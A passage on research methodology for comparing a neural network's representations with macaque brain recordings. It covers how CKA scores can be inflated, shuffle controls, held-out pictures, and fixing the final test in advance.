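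A gamed score can pass the first test, and even the second. If the network adds idle units that predict features common to both monkeys, its CKA with monkey B will rise, and it may also predict small components better. The deletion test and the decision variables computed from the network's own outputs would show that it doesn't use those features. If CKA rises only on the 1,600 training pictures, the simpler explanation is that the network fitted those pictures or monkey A's particular neurons.

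The outcome may well be mixed. If responses shuffled within categories work as well as unshuffled ones, and both work better than responses shuffled among all pictures, the network has probably learned the categories' average responses and little about individual pictures. That correspondence would be real but coarse, and category labels might have taught it more easily. If the other network's features work as well as the brain responses, the benefit comes from information about the pictures that doesn't have to come from a brain.

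With only two monkeys, the team can't say much about macaques in general, though it can repeat the experiment with the monkeys' roles reversed. Its intervals should reflect variation between training runs as well as between pictures. The team should decide before the final test which measure it will use to answer the question, and run that test once. If it changes the loss after seeing the results and tests again, it is selecting networks by the final measures too, and will need new recordings for an independent check.
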